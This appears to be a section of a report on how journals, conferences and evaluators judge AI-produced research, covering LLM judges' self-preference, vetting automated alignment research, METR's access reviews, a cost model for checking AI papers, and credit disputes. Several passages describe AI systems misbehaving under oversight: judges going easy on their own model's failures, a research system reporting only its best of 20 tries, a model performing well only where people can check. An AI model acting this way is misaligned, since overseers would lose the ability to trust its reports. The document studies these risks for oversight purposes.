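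*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that the label has little effect on these models' ratings, but a model could pass this test and still give higher ratings to Claude's style of writing.

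Using a judge from another company should help more, for much the same reason that courts want experts to be independent of the side that pays them. But independence is harder to establish for models. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs. To assess a judge's independence, an evaluator again needs to know where the model came from.

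Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families was less biased than single judges, but not completely fair. A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

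Evaluators can also test the judge on cases where people have already established what happened. Suppose two models each have 100 known failures, and the judge catches 90 of the failures by an unrelated model but only 85 of those by its own model. Without this test, the judge's own model would look safer, although both models had failed equally often. Evaluators also need to check whether the order of the answers affects the verdict, since Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when they swapped the two answers.

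These studies used medical advice, code, general questions and story ideas. Few measured how judges treat records of deception or sabotage, so evaluators also need to test judges on known cases of these.

### Checking the research or vetting the researcher

AI models can also carry out safety research, and the people who rely on it need some reason to trust it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating the output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone reading a physics textbook, for example, can work through its claims or look at the authors' reputation and the peer review.

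Most judgements use both an output's content and its origin. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an employer's checks may catch a programmer's innocent mistakes but not bugs the programmer has deliberately hidden. If the employer also has good reason to think the programmer is honest, the checks may be enough. People often have such evidence about a colleague, but much less about a new AI system.

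One way to vet a system is to test how well its performance carries over to harder problems. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3. This doesn't work if the model deliberately behaves well only where people can check, so researchers also want tools for examining its internal workings.

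How much vetting matters depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to improve a number, which makes progress easy to measure. In a 2026 study of AI systems that do safety research, Anthropic gave each of ten kinds of misbehaviour its own score, including sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Someone still has to check that a better score means less sycophancy in ordinary conversations and not just in the test.

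Suppose an AI system proves that a small network controlling a valve will never let the pressure exceed a set limit. Vetting the AI adds very little, because a proof checker can confirm the proof and engineers can check that the formal statement describes the real valve.

An experiment needs to be judged by both its content and its origin. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes a model lie less often. Other researchers can rerun the code, read the transcripts and repeat the test with new questions. But the system may have tried 20 useless methods and reported only the best. If each had a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and every figure in the report could still be correct. Repeating the experiment would probably expose the fluke, but researchers with a complete log of what the system tried would see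 the other 19 attempts immediately.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. For example, the system might argue that a model that is honest about small tasks will stay honest when it manages a business too complex for people to follow. By the time anyone can test this directly, it may be too late. People can look for gaps in the argument, but Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of settling questions by thought alone than by experiment or proof. Vetting the system therefore matters most for these arguments, although its success at experiments may not show that it is good at philosophy.

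Carlsmith would start with research that people can check, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a similar plan. Developers would first give AI agents tasks such as writing code and running experiments, and confirm that the agents weren't secretly pursuing other goals. They would then use the agents to build the safety case for each new generation of agents. Once the agents outperformed people at every relevant task, developers would hand over most of the research to them.

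Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who wrote that paper for the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much safety research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge with systematic errors. Agents could make undetected mistakes on these tasks and produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. Honest agents could also make such mistakes, so showing that the agents are honest wouldn't solve the problem.

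The disagreement is partly about how much of the work is fuzzy, and whether progress on the rest can make the fuzzy part clearer. Mistakes may have worse consequences here than in other fields. As Carlsmith points out, developers can try again if bad research ruins a training run, but they might not get a second chance after relying on a faulty safety case for a dangerous system.

### What outside evaluators can see

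Someone outside the company can also check how it reached its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial of this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to the most capable models it was using internally, including their raw reasoning. A model's reasoning may show whether it solved a problem or found a way to cheat, which a person can't tell from the final answer alone.

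METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to point out where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't fully check. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and promised a further review if the revisions materially affected its opinion.

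This kind of access is a useful check on process, but the companies decide whether to give it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. METR lists its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, and its 2025 assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. Without a company's cooperation, evaluators can test its released model but can't see how the model was trained or which results the company left out.

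Even with full access, people can't read every transcript from a large evaluation. An outside evaluator that uses a model to search them has to choose that model as carefully as the developer does. If it uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, its judge isn't independent of the company, even though the evaluator is.

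## How the rules fare as AI systems improve

An institution that refuses AI work loses little while most of that work is bad, but it loses more as more of the work becomes good. Better AI systems may also produce bad work that is harder to recognise, so improvement alone doesn't settle whether institutions should accept AI work.

### When AI outputs are worth checking

Suppose a journal can either check each AI-written paper it receives or refuse them all unread. The best choice depends on six quantities:

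- p, the share of AI papers that are good
- s, the chance that a good paper passes the check
- f, the chance that a bad paper passes
- v, the value of accepting a good paper
- L, the loss from accepting a bad one
- c, the cost of a check

A good paper brings in sv on average, and a bad one costs fL. The journal pays c either way, so its average gain per paper is

psv − (1 − p)fL − c.

Refusing a paper gains nothing. Checking therefore pays when this figure is above zero, which means

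p > (fL + c) / (sv + fL).

Suppose a journal gains 10 units from publishing a good paper, loses 20 from publishing a bad one and uses 1 to check each paper. If 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones pass the check, the journal should consider AI papers if more than (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 30% of them are good. If bad papers become more persuasive and 30% of them pass, this threshold rises to (6 + 1)/(8 + 6) = 50%.

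The journal can therefore end up worse off as AI improves. When 35% of papers are good and it uses the original check, it gains 0.5 units per paper. If the share of good papers rises to 45% but f also rises to 0.3, it loses 0.7 units per paper.

A better check lowers the threshold. Computer-checked proofs bring f close to zero, and the threshold falls to c/(sv), or 12.5%. If c is also only 0.1, the threshold is 1.25%, and a mathematics journal could gain from a system that is wrong 98 times in 100. Higher stakes raise the threshold. If accepting a bad paper about drug doses did 200 units of harm, the threshold would be 75% even with the original check.

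### What a ban saves

A ban on AI papers helps only if the journal can find them. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 submissions, 60% of the 800 human papers are good, and f is 0.3 for both kinds. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the human papers, and the journal rejects every flagged paper unread. The table gives the effect in the same units as before.

| AI papers that are good | AI papers caught | Gain from rejecting them | Loss on 8 human papers | Net effect |
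|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 160 | 448 | 11 | +437 |
| 30% | 40 | 112 | 11 | +101 |
| 45% | 40 | 28 | 11 | +17 |
| 55% | 40 | −28 | 11 | −39 |

The ban becomes less useful as detection weakens, and harmful once enough of the AI papers are good. The number of false accusations stays at eight, so as the detector catches fewer AI papers, the share of rejected authors who are innocent rises from about one in 21 to one in six. The table counts only the journal's loss, not the harm to innocent authors.

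Authors who declare their AI use fare even worse. Suppose 50 of the 200 AI users declare it, and the detector catches 20% of the other 150. The journal rejects 50 papers because of declarations and 30 because of the detector, so most of the AI users it punishes had been honest.

Many people ignore bans on AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers in which 22.5% of respondents working under the ban admitted using a model anyway. The hidden instructions described earlier caught 506 reviewers, which is about 6% of those under the ban even if the ban covered only half of the conference's 17,000 reviewers. The 1,486 people who answered the survey may not be typical, but the gap between 22.5% and 6% is large.

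People broke the looser rule too, with 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reporting a use that it explicitly forbade. The organisers assigned some reviewers to the two policies at random, and the policy had almost no effect on which papers they accepted. Because so many people broke the ban, this is weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers stopped using AI.

### What the formula leaves out

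The formula treats each paper separately, but a reviewer who checks an AI paper can't spend those hours on another one. When there is a queue, c should include the value of the papers that go unread as a result.

It also assumes that authors don't react to the rules. With the original numbers, checking is no longer worthwhile once more than 85% of AI papers are good. But if a journal announced that it would accept AI papers unread, that share would soon fall.

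Some authors could even benefit from submitting papers that are rejected. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) points out that AI conferences' acceptance rates are very stable, and cites an estimate of $15 for a fully automated paper. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of 10,000 papers, and someone adds 4,000 worthless ones for $60,000. If the conference keeps its usual rate, it will accept 3,500 papers instead of 2,500. The extra places will go to weaker genuine papers, which may include some by the person who submitted the worthless ones.

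Finally, p varies between systems, between fields, and between careful and careless users, so a single threshold for all "AI papers" can be right on average but wrong for most of the people it affects.

### AI papers under open review

Some of the best evidence on how the rules fare as AI systems improve comes from people who submitted AI work openly. The Japanese company Sakana AI got permission to submit three unedited papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which ones. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned.

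The workshop's acceptance of one of the three submitted papers overstates what the system could do unaided. The Decoder reports that people had provided the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. It also reports that workshops typically accept 60–70% of papers, compared with 20–30% at main conferences. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

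A larger test followed in October 2025 with Agents4Science, the first conference to have AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI models scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then read the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

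Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. Papers with an AI share of 95% or more at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for these papers and 21% for the rest. The gap is approximate because authors estimated AI's share themselves.

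If the check accepted 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones, as in the first example, a batch with 30% good papers would have an acceptance rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. The rate for fully automated papers was far lower. But main conferences that accept 20–30% of papers also fall below 31%, and people write most of those papers. Conference organisers evidently think a bad paper does less harm than the example assumes, or they value the comments that rejected authors receive. Comparing the two groups at Agents4Science is more informative, and papers with more human involvement did better.

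Human reviewers found some of the papers technically correct but uncreative. An economics professor liked a paper about simulated job markets and thought its results were "well supported". AI had done most of the work at every stage of that paper. References were a bigger problem. Only 111 submissions, about 44%, had no references that the organisers' software flagged as possibly invented.

The AI reviewers' scores differed widely. GPT-5's averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23, so the average submission would have cleared the cut-off of 4 if Gemini had been the only reviewer. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while a human reviewer of the same paper suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had reported only the good results. Using a different model as the judge may therefore produce a very different f.

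### Newer systems and newer checks

The models used in those two tests are well out of date, but the first results from 2026 in machine learning were still mixed. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers. Human reviewers assessed 140 of them, and an integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of those 140, or 28%.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the researchers behind two papers reviewed agents' work in depth and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Two papers is a very small sample, and experts may be stricter than usual with work so close to their own. But ordinary reviewers seem to have similar doubts, since *Science or Slop?* (2026) notes that most ICLR 2026 submissions with a high share of AI text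 were rejected.

By September, Google's ScientistTwo system was producing papers that scored higher than human papers accepted at leading conferences. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027* that the scores came from AI reviewers. Ananya (2026) had described the weakness of such tools two months earlier in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. ScientistTwo may do better research than its predecessors, or it may write in a way that AI reviewers score highly. Human reviewers who didn't know which papers were written by AI could help distinguish between these explanations.

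Mathematics has moved much faster. OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in October 2026. That same month, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Computers can also check many of these results, so a university could sensibly welcome AI proofs while its machine learning department remains wary of AI papers.

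AI may improve the checks in other fields too. After the AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews, its organisers received 5,834 survey responses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey did not measure how many errors the reviews caught.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares review scores with the final decisions at ICLR 2026. Among papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the chance that an accepted paper outscored a rejected one was 80% using human scores, 75% using AI scores and 88% using both. The people making the decisions could see the reviews, so the figures partly measure the reviews' influence rather than their accuracy. The figures still support using AI reviews in addition to human ones.

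AI reviewers also don't always favour machine writing. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a platform for human and AI authors, they scored AI-generated papers lower than human-written ones, both among the papers that human experts accepted and among those the experts rejected.

The most promising checks involve running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote and reviewed 936 studies. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. If that pattern holds, AI will lower f most in fields where a computer can repeat the work.

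### A contest that ignores origin

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of judging persuasive work because it scores entrants' probabilities once the answer is known and gives no points for fluent explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people and AI systems both enter the site's Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, such as whether the US would attack Iran.

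In the spring 2026 contest, people took the top two places and an AI came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held half of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won.

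With only fifty questions, luck could have a large effect on the result. A separate comparison by Metaculus suggests that the best human forecasters and the best bots are about equal. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

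Metaculus combined all 274 bots into one team, which trailed the professionals by 12 points. Banning AI forecasts because the typical bot is poor would also exclude the ten bots that match professionals. A contest scored on results separates the good bots from the poor ones, and its organizers don't need to know how any of them works.

Few institutions can get such a clear verdict. Journals would have to wait years to learn whether some theories are right. Even in forecasting, some forecasts are hard to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) asks whether AI can handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one side wins, so nobody can directly score a forecast of what would have happened if the other side had won.

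### Who gets the credit

Even a perfect check on a result doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 led to a dispute over credit, described in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

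Lean can confirm the theorem, but settling this argument would take dated drafts, messages and records of what the model had access to, most of which only the company holds. More capable AI makes such disputes more likely, because a hint about a promising method may now be enough for someone else to finish the proof within days.

Young mathematicians already worry about this. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. One respondent described a visitor who heard about a group's unfinished work and privately sent its leader an AI-generated proof of a problem the group had agreed to work on with little AI. Others said they had become afraid to discuss their research, which is one of the main ways mathematicians help each other.

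Nearly 70% of survey respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, also reports from the survey's charts that only 9% had become more likely to stay, 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 76% expected a permanent academic job to be harder to get.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey was informal. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It also measures intentions, and some respondents who feel discouraged will stay. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, which may have changed their views again.

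One student who avoids AI to learn said that others who use it have more publications, and doubted that people disclose their use honestly. A hiring committee that counts papers rewards people who use AI, whether or not they understand what they submitted. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because readers can infer less about an author from a correct and useful paper.

Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to give up the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. Disputes over credit would then matter less for careers, though people would presumably still mind losing recognition for their ideas.

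In August 2026, before rejecting ten papers, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, invited their authors to talk. Authors turned up for seven of the papers, and for three of those they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026). Shah had chosen papers that already looked bad, so the share is weak evidence about submissions in general. But he didn't have to prove that AI wrote anything, and an author who had used AI and understood the result could have answered.

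### Beginners and human-only forums

AI can already do many of the tasks that train beginners. One survey respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. The respondent learned a lot from the work and gained a mentor. AI could probably do the calculation now, but the respondent wants senior mathematicians to keep giving such problems to students.

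That amounts to an origin rule for training, and it makes sense however good AI becomes, because the calculation matters little as a product. The rule doesn't require journals to ban AI-generated papers. A supervisor can ask a student to work through a problem unaided and explain it at the blackboard, while using AI for other research. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise want students to learn both with and without AI.

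Not every beginner wants protection. Some survey respondents said AI had made them faster and helped them understand papers without waiting for their adviser. Another compared AI to calculators, which never stopped people from learning arithmetic if they wanted to understand it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a calculator doesn't choose the method or write the proof. One respondent who had begun asking AI to explain arguments found that each one they didn't struggle through themselves made the next one harder.

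Some people also want places where only humans take part. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so society shouldn't divide its resources according to who or what produces the most truths. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true may disagree, but both can have what they want, just as a marathon can exclude bicycles without denying that they are faster. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that a panel at MIT discussed opportunities for "AI vegans", mathematicians who do without AI.

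A human-only seminar is easy to run because people can see who is speaking, although a speaker may still have prepared with AI. An anonymous online forum is much harder to keep human-only because it has to rely on members' honesty or on detectors, which lead to false accusations as they do under any other ban. Members who joined because they share the forum's aim may be more willing to follow the rule than authors who need a publication.

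### Keeping people able to check

Institutions also need people who understand AI work well enough to judge it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) notes that computers confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before people had worked out how it succeeded. The computer check may be enough to trust the theorem, but someone still has to explain the ideas before others can build on them.

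One survey respondent's project stalled for several weeks because of a relevant AI-written paper. The respondent couldn't understand the main theorem as stated, and none of the human authors could explain it clearly. A journal could have prevented this by requiring a readable account (a content rule) or an author who can answer questions (an accountability rule).

Both rules depend on a supply of trained people, and a journal's decisions today affect that supply. If students leave the field or never learn to build an argument, future reviewers may miss more bad papers. In the first example, a rise in f from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect whether AI papers have become more persuasive or reviewers have become less skilled.

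AI checkers could make up for some of that loss, and in formal mathematics they already do much of the checking. In other fields, people still need to find out how often the checkers are wrong. For instance, a medical journal could let AI review most of its papers but have specialists assess a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict. The specialists would need enough practice at reviewing without AI to notice what the AI had missed.
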